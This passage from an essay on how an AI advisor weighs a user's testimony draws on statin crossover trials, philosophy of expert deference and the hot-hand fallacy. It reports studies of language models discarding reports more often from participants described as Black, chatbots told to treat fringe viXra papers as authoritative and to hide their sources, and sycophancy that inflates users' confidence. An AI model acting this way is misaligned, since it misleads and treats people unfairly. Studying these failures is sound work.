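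Models often put the participant's reliability at exactly 0.5, which gives the report no weight. The racial gap was widest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort, which did this in 46% of sessions when the participant was described as Black and 9% when described as white. For one pair of descriptions the gap was even larger, with a rate of 77% for a Black elementary-school boy and 17% for a white one. The rate was 13% for a participant with no description.

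When Luna assessed participants, it rated those described as Black slightly more reliable, with an average of 0.85 against 0.81. Across all sessions, their average was lower, at 0.69 against 0.78. An audit that excluded the sessions where Luna declined to assess the participant would therefore find a small bias in the opposite direction.

The pattern did not hold for every model. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report, while Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded 73% of them, with no clear racial difference in the matched descriptions. The larger OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, mostly trusted reports either fully or not at all, and discarded them somewhat more often when participants were described as white. Claude Fable 5.1 was harder to assess because a safety filter blocked 54% of its sessions. Models also discarded more reports when the description included an irrelevant detail, such as being left-handed.

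Models seem to discard a report as a separate decision, not as an extreme form of distrust. If they had only trusted some participants less, many of their answers should have fallen just above 0.5, but no configuration put more than 1.4% of its answers between 0.5 and 0.6. The prompt defined 0.5 as "no information", which might have encouraged models to choose it. When Arnold and colleagues removed that definition, Luna chose 0.5 less often, but the racial gap remained, at 27% against 3%.

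The most common justification was that the participant had no track record. That is a reason to be uncertain about *q*, but not to set it to one half, which would mean expecting strangers to be wrong as often as they are right. For a single report, the formula uses only the average of the plausible values. If an advisor thinks a stranger's reliability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, with every value equally likely, it should use 0.75.

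The difference grows as reports accumulate. Five independent participants who are each right 80% of the time, all reporting a red chip from urns with *p* at 0.8, have a combined likelihood ratio of about 43. That takes even odds to 98%. An advisor that discards each report stays at 50%, however many people agree. (One user repeating a claim five times doesn't have this effect, because the same mistake could lie behind all five.)

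Telling the models to be careful made things worse. When Arnold and colleagues warned Luna, at low effort, that reports were "not always accurate", its trust in the participants it assessed fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.77. But it discarded 72% of reports from participants described as Black, up from 34%, and 37% from those described as white, up from 13%. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, it discarded 63–93% of reports from every group.

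Feedback on outcomes worked better. In a twelve-round version, the experimenters scored the model's stated reliability and showed it after each round whether the report had been true. Luna at first rated almost nobody as reliable, but its average rating reached 0.76 as the record grew, close to the true 0.8. In four of the five configurations tested this way, the racial gap fell below 0.02 by the last rounds. An advisor talking to a trader seldom gets this kind of feedback, and an urn game is much simpler than a conversation about money. Still, being unable to verify a trader's returns is a reason to lower *q*, and an advisor that then ignores the returns makes the same mistake as these models.

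### Questions that recover the missing information

The advisor can find out much of what is missing by asking:

- How many accounts and strategies have you tried, including any you closed or tested only on past prices? The answer can change the likelihood ratio from 1.4 to 0.19.
- When did you start trading, and how did the other years go? This shows whether the twelve months are the whole record or its best part.
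- What did the whole account return, after costs, counting shares you still hold and leaving out money you paid in?
- Did you settle on the method before the year began? If so, and if it was the only one, the result needs almost no correction for multiple trials.
- Did software or an AI agent choose the method, and how many did it test?
- Which trades lost the most? A trader who can't name any is probably remembering selectively.

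It is better to ask these questions before explaining why they matter, because a user who has just learned that nine failed strategies would ruin their case has a reason to forget some of them. The answers are also unverified, so for a decision as large as leaving a job, the advisor should suggest that the user check them against yearly statements from every account they have held. A statement from the winning account alone would confirm the 30% but not show how the other accounts did.

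## When a person's own data is the better guide

The trader's evidence carries less weight after allowing for luck, faulty memory and unmentioned accounts. But on some questions a user's own experience deserves more weight than any statistic. Suppose a user says they stopped taking a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, because it made their legs ache. The advisor replies that in trials, muscle pain was almost as common among people taking a placebo, a tablet with no drug in it. The user can fairly object that the trials studied other people, and that their own reaction to the drug may be different.

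### What an average leaves open

A trial compares groups, so it measures a drug's average effect. The user wants to know the individual treatment effect, which is the difference between their own outcomes with and without the drug. Daza (2026) explains in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* that nobody can observe this directly, because at any given time a person either takes the drug or doesn't, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Researchers usually deal with this by designing trials in which the effect should not vary much between participants.

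If the effect varies from person to person, the average can be a poor guide. According to *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials*, antidepressants have an average effect of about two points on a standard depression scale, less than the three to seven points researchers assume a patient needs to benefit. That average could mean that every patient gains two points, or that one in ten gains 20 points and the rest gain nothing. A patient who improved a great deal might be that one in ten.

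The user also has information the advisor lacks, since only the user can feel their own pain. Howard, Wood and Francis (2022) warn in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* that a patient may take trial statistics as an accusation of lying, because the statistics don't explain why that patient is suffering.

### Varying outcomes and varying effects

A patient who improves on a drug hasn't necessarily responded to it, because the illness might have eased anyway. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* illustrates this with a simulated trial of 30 patients. Outcomes vary in both the drug and placebo groups, and the two groups overlap, so ranking the patients in the drug group and calling the best ones "responders" doesn't show that the drug helped them. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* calls most statements about responders "articles of faith", because researchers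 have demonstrated real differences in response in only a few cases.

One way to look for such differences is to compare how widely outcomes vary in the two groups:

variance with treatment = variance without it + variance of the effect + 2 × covariance of the effect and the untreated outcome

If the effect is the same for everyone, the last two terms are zero and outcomes vary equally in both groups. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* applied this test to published trials and roughly estimated that outcomes varied more in the treated group than in the control group for one intervention in 14.

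However, the test can easily miss real differences. Suppose untreated outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points, individual effects have a standard deviation of 3, and the two are unrelated. The treated group's standard deviation is then √109, or about 10.4, and a trial would need about 2,200 people in each group for the difference in standard deviations to reach two standard errors. If the people who would have done worst without treatment gain the most, the variance may not rise at all.

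Repetition is more reliable. *Response heterogeneity* explains that researchers can identify real differences in response by giving each participant both the treatment and the placebo more than once. Such trials are rare because they are slow and expensive. They also fail when a treatment's effects don't wear off, as with psychotherapy.

### How a single-patient trial works

Researchers can also run a trial on one person, called an N-of-1 trial. To find out whether the statin causes the user's pain, a doctor could divide a year into one-month periods, half with the statin and half with a placebo. Each period has to be long enough for the previous treatment to wear off (known as washout) and for an effect to appear.

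Someone outside the trial puts the periods in random order, so that the statin months don't coincide with, say, winter or the user's bad spells. The tablets look identical, and neither the user nor the doctor knows which are which. This is called blinding, and it keeps the user's expectations the same in both kinds of month. The user scores the pain every day instead of relying on memory. At the end, the doctor reveals the order and compares the scores.

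Scores on neighbouring days tend to be similar, so 30 daily scores contain much less information than 30 independent ones, and the analysis has to allow for this. Daza describes a trial that two researchers ran on themselves to find out whether sleeping less raises blood glucose the next day. It had eight periods of three days, and a sensor took a reading about every 14 minutes. Only one of the two collected enough data to analyze. The first analysis found a slight rise after a short night's sleep, with a p-value of 0.023, but the p-value rose to 0.66 when the researchers adjusted their model. With so few periods, the result depended on the choice of model, even with about a hundred readings a day.

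Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how many periods the user might need. The prior can come from *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022), which combined 19 blinded trials with about 124,000 participants. Muscle pain or weakness affected 27.1% of those given a statin and 26.6% of those given a placebo. The gap was widest in the first year, when the drug still caused only about one in 15 of the muscle symptoms reported by people taking it.

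A person could pair each statin month with a placebo month. If the drug does nothing, the statin month will be the worse of the two half the time. If the person does react to the drug, it might be worse nine times in ten. Each pair in which the statin month is worse would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Three such pairs in a row would raise the probability that the drug is responsible from one in 15 (about 7%) to 29%, and six would raise it to 71%.

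### SAMSON and StatinWISE

Two British trials did this with people who blamed statins for their symptoms. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first, called SAMSON. Its 60 participants had all given up statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting, and none intended to try again. Each received 12 monthly bottles in random order. Four contained a statin, four a placebo and four were empty. They scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day on a phone app, and could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill. Forty-nine completed the year.

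| Type of month | Average symptom score | Months in which the patient stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Statin | 16.3 | 46 of 213 (22%) |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 38 of 221 (17%) |
| No tablets | 8.0 | not applicable |

Patients felt much worse when they took tablets, but it made little difference what the tablets contained. Neither gap between statin and placebo was statistically significant. When people feel ill because they expect a treatment to harm them, doctors call it the nocebo effect. Howard and colleagues measured its share of the symptoms with a ratio:

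nocebo ratio = (placebo score − no-tablet score) / (statin score − no-tablet score)

Patients' symptom scores rose by 7.4 on placebo and 8.3 on statin tablets, so a placebo produced about 90% of the extra symptoms they had on statins.

This 90% is an average. Howard and colleagues had planned to calculate a ratio for each patient, but some patients felt no worse on statins than on no tablets, which made the denominator zero or negative. The planned analysis gave 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62 to 67, so they pooled the patients instead. The daily scores of individual patients were more informative. One patient had severe symptoms all year with or without tablets, another had almost none, and a third felt worse on both kinds of tablet. At least one may have reacted to the drug itself.

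Each patient then discussed their own results with a doctor and a nurse. Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again, including 10 who had stopped tablets early during the trial because of side effects. The trial had no comparison group that received only the published statistics, so some of the 30 might have restarted anyway. But these patients had already given up statins for good, so the trial probably persuaded many of them.

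*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports on StatinWISE, a larger trial with 200 patients. The trial had three two-month periods on a statin and three on a placebo, and patients scored their muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 in the last week of each. Scores were 0.11 points lower on the statin, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.14. Since there were no periods without tablets, the trial could not separate the nocebo effect from ordinary aches. Also, 86 patients did not finish.

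Of the 113 who finished and received their results, 74 had restarted statins or intended to. The exceptions are hard to identify. Seventeen patients had symptoms at least one point worse on the statin and were told that the drug might be contributing, but some of them probably got this result by chance. By the calculation above, even someone who felt worse on the statin in all three pairs would have only a 29% chance of really reacting to it, though a large difference in scores would raise that figure.

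### Real symptoms and mistaken causes

The patients in SAMSON were right that they felt worse on statins. Their symptoms were about twice as bad in statin months as in months without tablets, and an advisor who cited the large trials to deny this would have been wrong. But most of the patients were wrong about the cause, which the large trials had identified correctly. The same may be true of many other complaints about statins. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) checked 66 other side effects listed on the labels against blinded trials and found good evidence for only four, which did not include memory problems, depression or poor sleep.

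Many of the patients had tested their explanation, and 12 had tried at least four different drugs or doses. Howard and colleagues explain that such informal tests are misleading because people tend to stop a drug when they feel worst and restart it when they feel well. Because of regression to the mean, they will usually improve after stopping and get worse after restarting, even if the drug has no effect. Stopping and restarting on a fixed schedule prevents this error, but without a placebo, patients would still blame the drug for a nocebo effect.

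Quick relief after stopping a statin is also weak evidence that the drug caused the symptoms. In SAMSON, symptoms fell by more than half within three days 50% of the times patients stopped a statin and 60% of the times they stopped a placebo. Even if every true reaction faded that quickly, quick relief would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. That would raise the probability that the drug is responsible from one in 15 (about 7%) to about 11%.

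An advisor should believe a user who says of a drug, "my legs ache when I take it," and still doubt that the drug is the cause. It can likewise accept that a trader made a 30% return and doubt that skill produced it.

### Language models and personal health data

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* announced that users in the United States could connect their medical records and Apple Health data. This gives the advisor a more complete record than symptoms described from memory, but the advisor still has to read it correctly and avoid inventing causes.

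Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these skills in *WearableQA*. They gave 14 language models the records of 200 real people, with up to 500 days of sleep, heart rate and activity data, and asked 4,084 questions with ten possible answers each. The best model answered 72.9% correctly and the worst 19.6%, and most scored below 60%. The models generally had trouble calculating answers from the raw measurements, which an advisor must do to tell a user whether their sleep really got worse.

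In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5 nano) to explain days when college students had slept less, moved less or felt worse than usual. Another model checked the 14,922 explanations for 16 kinds of unsupported claim. Explanations written without special instructions contained a little over two of these kinds on average. Typically, they described the day correctly and then blamed stress or fatigue, although the data didn't establish the cause.

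More data did not reliably help. In one of the three data sets, adding the student's classes and deadlines left the rate of unsupported claims unchanged, perhaps because these details also gave the models material for new stories. Instructions to stay within the evidence reduced the rate by about 40% overall, but by roughly 60% for GPT-5 nano and much less for Qwen. Larger models may do better. The scoring is also somewhat subjective, since two human reviewers agreed only 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any unsupported claim.

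*Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) sensibly proposes using the model to suggest a possible cause and an N-of-1 trial to test it when uncertainty is high.

### When personal data should dominate

A user's own data should outweigh the population average when people differ widely in how they respond, the user's results are not too noisy, and the effect appears and fades quickly enough for the user to repeat the test many times.

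The question of whether milk gives a user stomach aches meets all these conditions. Only some adults digest milk sugar poorly, so the average effect of milk is of little use to one person. Symptoms usually come within hours and are gone the next day, and lactose-free milk can serve as a placebo if someone else pours it. A user could compare the two six times in a couple of weeks. If the noise in one comparison is as large as the spread of true effects between people, the credibility formula gives four comparisons a weight of 80%, compared with 8% for four years of trading.

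Researchers can also estimate whether a personal trial is worthwhile. *Protocol for randomized personalized trial for stress management* does this for mindfulness, yoga and brisk walking, using an index based on how much responses vary within and between participants.

A user's own data can show whether a statin makes their legs ache, but not whether it protects their heart. Reith and colleagues' 2022 article cites an estimate that lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L for five years prevents about 25 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 1,000 people without existing vascular disease. Someone who takes a statin for five years and has no heart attack has learned almost nothing about whether it worked, because they probably wouldn't have had one anyway. They can't repeat those five years without the drug, so they have to rely on other people's data.

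The trader's question is much more like the one about the heart. As in the shrinkage example, luck varies far more from year to year than true edges vary between traders. Each new observation takes a year, and the trader can't repeat a year under the same conditions. The noise comes from the market, not the measurement, so it doesn't help that a brokerage statement measures returns far more precisely than anyone can score pain. Blinding and randomisation wouldn't remove that noise either.

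A day trader who makes hundreds of separate bets comes closer to meeting the conditions. The user is also the best source on some things that matter for trading full time, such as how well they sleep after a large loss and how many months their savings would last. The advisor has no reason to prefer an average on those points.

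## When a layperson disagrees with the experts

Most financial economists would doubt that the trader has an edge. An advisor that shares this doubt knows the economists' work only from text, while the user has traded for a year. Philosophers have long asked how far a layperson should defer to experts, and they disagree mainly about what the layperson may do with their own evidence.

### Why deference can be rational

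Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that people can rationally believe a claim without having any evidence for it themselves, if they have good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies, and many could not judge them if they did. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig cites a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it.

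Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise objections, but only experts can tell whether an objection is any good, so the layperson may have to drop one that still seems convincing. Hardwig advises patients against reading up on an illness and then diagnosing themselves. But he allows people to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, dishonest or under pressure from colleagues. If the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgment where possible.

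This argument applies only to questions that experts have investigated. Economists have studied how often traders beat the market, but none of them has examined this user's account. The user should therefore defer to them on how rare an edge is and how little one year of trading can show, but has no reason to defer on which shares they bought or why. The AI advisor should also remember that it is repeating the economists' conclusion, and that repeating it doesn't strengthen the case against an edge.

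In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi disputes the assumption that experts are more reliable. He cites evidence that experts have much the same biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This is a reason to trust experts less, but it doesn't make the novice more reliable. The evidence also applies better to professionals who predict which shares will rise than to economists who count how many of those professionals succeed, and the trader disagrees with the economists.

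### Choosing which experts to trust

The user may reply that some experts agree with them, such as a successful fund manager who says careful amateurs can beat the market. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records.

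Novices can't check most of an expert's argument, but they can notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warns that quick and smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise, since skilled debaters can produce them without knowing more than their opponent. The warning applies even more to a language model, which writes fluently whether or not it is right.

Agreement among experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. If expert X believes a claim and expert Y agrees, then:

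likelihood ratio of both = likelihood ratio of X's belief × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

Suppose an expert, X, is right 80% of the time, which gives X's opinion a likelihood ratio of 4 (80% to 20%). If a second expert, Y, is equally reliable and independent of X, their agreement has a ratio of 16. If Y repeats whatever X believes, the ratio stays at 4, and a hundred more people who repeat X would not raise it. If Y would agree 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, the ratio is 6. An advisor that has read a thousand articles against stock picking should therefore not count them as a thousand independent experts, because many of the articles repeat the same few studies.

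Bias is often easier for a novice to check. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In the trader's case, both sides have a financial interest. Brokers earn more when people trade, while S&P Dow Jones Indices, whose scorecards show most active funds trailing their benchmarks, earns money by licensing its indices to funds.

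Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a novice can often check a prediction they could not have made themselves. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. The trader could likewise write down each trade in advance and let a friend check the results, though a convincing record would probably take decades.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether methods like Goldman's reliably lead novices to better judgments. Like Goldman, however, it holds that trying to settle the question directly is worse, because a novice who does this is competing with the experts at what they were trained to do.

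### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further than Hardwig and argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on a question, which philosophers call preemption. The person still has those reasons but no longer weighs them, much as a driver who accepts traffic law doesn't weigh a red light against being late. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS devices as authorities in this sense.

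Zagzebski's main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do, then whenever I overrule it I return to my own higher error rate, so I do best by never overruling it. She also describes an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern by predicting green 75% of the time, and are right only about 62.5% of the time.

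In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) objects that preemption leaves people defenceless when an authority says something outrageous. Zagzebski replies that if a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can recognize the order as outrageous only by comparing it with what they already know, and Lackey points out that this comparison is weighing. She adds that people would do better than the rats if they followed an authority except when they knew it was wrong.

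Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a layperson 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The expert's answer has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the layperson's own evidence 1.5, so the layperson should always accept the expert's answer, as Raz says. But they should be 93% confident in it when their own evidence agrees and 86% confident when it doesn't, whereas preemption gives 90% in both cases. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) likewise describes preemption as especially problematic when the person and the authority already agree.

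Sometimes the layperson's evidence is stronger. If a user tests their own reaction to milk with a method that is right 95% of the time, the result has a likelihood ratio of 19. Starting from even odds, if a doctor who is right 90% of the time disagrees, the user still has a 68% chance of being right. Under preemption, they would have to ignore the test for as long as they regarded the doctor as the better guide.

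Zagzebski gives a person's own experience a role in choosing authorities. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), she says that the only test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything else in one's mind. For example, she stops trusting her memory of turning off the sprinklers when she hears them come on. Lackey replies that people raised in a cult can reflect conscientiously and still trust its leader, because the cult has shaped the beliefs they reflect with.

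Weighing is the better general rule, but a layperson can easily double-count evidence that the experts have already considered. A user's argument that chart patterns predict prices, for example, adds almost nothing to economists' conclusion, because they have tested that idea on far more data. But they have not seen the user's twelve months of results or heard about a component shortage that the user noticed at work. The advisor should add only evidence that the experts have not considered. *To preempt or not to preempt* similarly concludes that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's.

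Lackey instead proposes treating experts as advisors, whose testimony is evidence and who can explain it. She describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a colleague's word. The oncologist may well know that this is true, but she can't answer questions about it, so Lackey thinks she should not simply assert it. An AI advisor has only second-hand knowledge of markets, but it can still meet this standard if it can explain why active investors trail the index on average and how researchers separate luck from skill. If it can say only that "experts agree", it should admit that it has nothing more to offer.

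### Epistemic modesty and its critics

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) defends a position close to preemption. Lewis argues that one's own conviction should count no more than that of any other equally well-placed person. If two such people put the probability that a tree is an oak at 80% and 40%, both should move to 60%, because an outsider who knew only their figures would have no reason to favour either. He argues that a layperson's conviction should count for next to nothing against experts, because they are far more reliable.

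Lewis opens with the example of a mother who wants to start day trading by betting against Google's shares. Lewis would rather ask her who is on the other side of the trade, and whether she really expects to beat a hedge fund with more data and better computers, than debate whether Google is overvalued.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argues against this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks institutions often leave obvious problems unsolved, so people should ask whether anyone had both the ability and the incentive to correct a particular error. If someone did, an outsider who thinks they have found such an error is probably mistaken. Otherwise, the experts' failure to act on an idea is only weak evidence against it.

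His question can be stated as a likelihood ratio. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before the advisor considers that no expert has acted on it. If experts would never act on a false claim, the likelihood ratio of their inaction is the chance that they would have missed a true one.

| Claim | Chance that experts would have missed it if true | Probability after counting their inaction |
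|---|---|---|
| A large chipmaker's shares are badly mispriced | 1% | 0.1% |
| An unpatentable remedy helps with a neglected illness | 70% | 7% |

The percentages are illustrative, but they differ because analysts have the ability and incentive to correct a large chipmaker's share price. Yudkowsky and Lewis would therefore both side against the trader in that case.

The incentives are much weaker for the remedy. Yudkowsky's example is his partner's winter depression, which a standard light box had not helped. He found no study of much brighter light, perhaps because no company could profit much from showing that ordinary bulbs work. So he filled their home with bulbs and reported that it seemed to help. This is weak evidence that the light was responsible, because there was no placebo or repeated comparison, but the bulbs were cheap and fairly safe to try.

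Lewis would probably not object to trying a remedy that experts have never tested. His rule is to believe experts where they agree and to have little confidence in any answer where they don't, and experts have not agreed that an untested remedy fails. In the discussion of his essay, he adds that it can be worth acting as if one's own view were right in order to investigate it, while still believing the consensus. The disagreement is about how confident a person should be before the results are in.

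Lewis also replies that Yudkowsky's argument requires both that experts are often wrong for institutional reasons and that outsiders can tell when they are. He finds the book's evidence for the second claim thin. One of its two main examples is a criticism of the Bank of Japan that Yudkowsky took from a recognized authority, so he was choosing between experts. The other is the single case of the lights. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) gives a stronger example, the AIDS activists of ACT-UP, who successfully challenged credentialed experts. But it adds that such challenges probably take a lot of organization and hard work, and succeed only on very narrow questions. A user who has only read a few articles hasn't done that kind of work.

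Modesty can also make a group less accurate. If everyone reports an opinion they have already adjusted toward other people's, anyone who averages those opinions counts some of them more than once. One reader of Lewis's essay simulated a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight in turn, each mixing their own estimate with the average so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. Lewis recommends keeping two estimates, one based on your own reading of the evidence and one that takes other people's views into account. An advisor can give the user both.

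Strong modesty may also undermine itself. A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a summary of the essay, asks what a modest person should do if experts on reasoning reject strong modesty. That person would have to defer to the experts and give up strong modesty.

### The hot hand

Sometimes lay opinion turns out to be right. Basketball players, coaches and fans have long believed in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) tested this in *The Hot Hand in Basketball* and concluded that it was an illusion. For decades, psychologists used the belief as a standard example of people seeing patterns in chance.

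In a controlled experiment, 26 college players took up to 100 shots each from a distance at which they were expected to make about half. On average they made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was not statistically significant, so the researchers saw no evidence of a hot hand.

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a mistake in this comparison. The comparison is valid only if a player with no hot hand would do equally well after hits and after misses, which is false in a short sequence. They illustrate the problem with someone who flips a fair coin three times, writes down the result of every flip that comes right after a head, and calculates what share of those results are heads.

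| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

All eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them contain at least one recorded flip. The average share of heads in those six is 2.5/6, or about 42%. The coin is still fair, since four of the eight recorded flips are heads. The average falls below one half because it weights each sequence equally, even though sequences with more heads contribute more flips. HHH contributes two heads but counts no more than HTT, which contributes one tail.

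The original study did the same with players, calculating a percentage for each one and then averaging. Miller and Sanjurjo show that a player with no hot hand who makes exactly half of 100 shots would be expected to shoot about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. A small positive difference was therefore evidence for the hot hand. Correcting each player's figures raised the average difference from 3 points to 13, which is statistically significant. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season shot 12 points better than the median one.

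A second method gave similar results. Miller and Sanjurjo shuffled each player's hits and misses and compared the real order with the shuffled ones. The bias affects both equally, so the comparison avoids it. They also found differences of 4 to 18 percentage points, after correcting for the bias, in other controlled shooting experiments and in the NBA's three-point contest.

It is less clear how well people judge the hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo consider it likely that players and coaches sometimes see it where it doesn't exist or overestimate its effect. In the original study, players bet on upcoming shots, and the researchers concluded that the players could not predict the outcomes. A later reanalysis found that shots went in about 7 percentage points more often when the bettor had predicted a hit. Data from real games are harder to interpret, because defenders guard a player more closely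 after a few hits.

The case is awkward for both sides of the modesty debate. Someone who followed Lewis's rule would have been wrong about the hot hand for about thirty years. But Yudkowsky's question would not have helped much either, since many statisticians could have found the mistake and made their names by overturning such a famous result. Two economists finally settled the matter with a proof and a new analysis of the original data. The players' insistence had not settled it, because people would probably report streaks even if shooting were random.

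### What one vindication is worth

A user who cites the hot hand offers weak evidence that experts dismiss what practitioners know, because people retell the stories in which outsiders were right and forget most of the others. If 2% of lay challenges to an expert consensus succeed, 1,000 challenges produce 980 mostly forgotten failures and 20 successes, which are enough stories to fill a book. If an advisor already knew of 2 successes in 100 comparable challenges, adding the hot hand would raise the success rate only from 2% to about 3%.

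A vindication is stronger evidence about claims that involve the same mistake than about other claims. Miller and Sanjurjo's result is a good reason to recheck other studies that compare what happens after streaks in short sequences. The doubts about the trader's edge rest instead on low base rates and on the noise in one year of returns, and their result affects neither. Markets also resemble a real game more than a shooting experiment, since other traders respond to a successful method much as defenders respond to a hot player.

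### A chatbot told to trust fringe physics

A user can also bring an advisor documents by people who reject the consensus. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this by building two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and giving each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative science. One set was about gravitational waves and the other was about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure this constant but cannot derive it from theory.

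The researchers instructed the chatbots to treat the ten papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. They did not retrain the model. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic. The team then asked these chatbots and the standard model eleven basic questions, and two physicists marked each full answer out of ten.

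The standard model's answers scored between 6 and 10, and the fringe chatbots' answers between 0 and 2. When asked whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, the standard model answered that nobody has found one yet. A fringe chatbot answered yes and listed explanations based on sphere packing, knots, chaos theory and the golden ratio. Its answers were fluent and detailed, and the non-physicists on the team said they could not have spotted the errors without help.

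The fringe chatbot also described the formulas in its papers as "mutually consistent", although the papers derive the number from unrelated principles. One paper predicts about 136.85 for a quantity that physicists have measured at about 137.036. By Goldman's standard, such papers support each other very little, because they agree that an explanation exists but contradict each other about what it is.

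The experiment shows that a short set of instructions and a few documents can make a model wrongly answer questions it would otherwise get right, without sounding any less expert. The instructions in effect imposed Zagzebski's preemption with a badly chosen authority. The chatbots had to let the papers replace everything else the model had learned, including anything that might have shown the papers were wrong.

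The chatbots were following instructions, so the experiment does not show that a model would abandon the consensus merely because a user uploaded fringe papers. To test that, researchers would have to supply the same papers without the instructions. The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and written the questions, though the gap in marks is too large for this to explain much of it. The questions were also easy for the standard model, because mainstream physics dominates its training data. Collins and colleagues also asked several models to write up an impossible discovery involving a neutron star of ten solar masses, about four times the maximum. Only one or two models noticed the problem.

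Suppose the user uploads ten newsletters about chart patterns and tells the advisor to rely on them. The advisor can do so when summarizing what the newsletters recommend. But if the user asks whether to trade full time, the advisor should treat the newsletters as evidence, check whether they draw on the same source, and say where they conflict with the records of actual traders.

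## How language models respond to a user's assertions

The trader may tell the advisor "my trades returned 30% while the index returned 12%" and "I'm sure I have an edge". The first statement is evidence, because skilled traders get such returns more often than unskilled traders do. The second is an assertion, which only states the conclusion the trader wants the advisor to reach.

### What an assertion is worth

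An assertion can still carry some information. Suppose that after a year like the user's, 90% of traders with an edge and 60% of traders without one would say they were sure they had one. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the probability of an edge from 2.7% to about 4%. The 90% and 60% are guesses, and the 60% may be too low. If the trader is sure only because of the 30% return, which the advisor has already counted, the advisor should add almost nothing for the trader's conviction.

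Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use the term in-context updating for any revision a model makes to its answer because of information in the prompt or conversation. They call it factual sycophancy when the model moves toward a mistaken belief that the user has stated without support. They judge a revision by the information the model had at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By this standard, a model can reasonably change its answer to match a rare misprint in a good textbook, but not abandon a correct answer because the user dislikes it.

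A language model can mislead a user by agreeing with them, even if everything it says is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle, in which participants try to discover the rule behind number sequences such as 2-4-6. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and sees only examples that fit the guess will grow more confident without getting closer to the real rule. An ordinary language model suppressed discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. People discovered the rule five times as often when the examples came from the true rule regardless of their guess. An advisor that responds to the trader's conviction by listing accurate reasons why the winning trades were clever could mislead the trader in the same way.

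### Varying who makes the claim

Researchers have usually attributed sycophancy to training on human ratings, which rewards agreement because people rate agreeable answers more highly. Shapira and colleagues suspected that this explanation overstates the user's role, and that models might follow almost any claim in the prompt.

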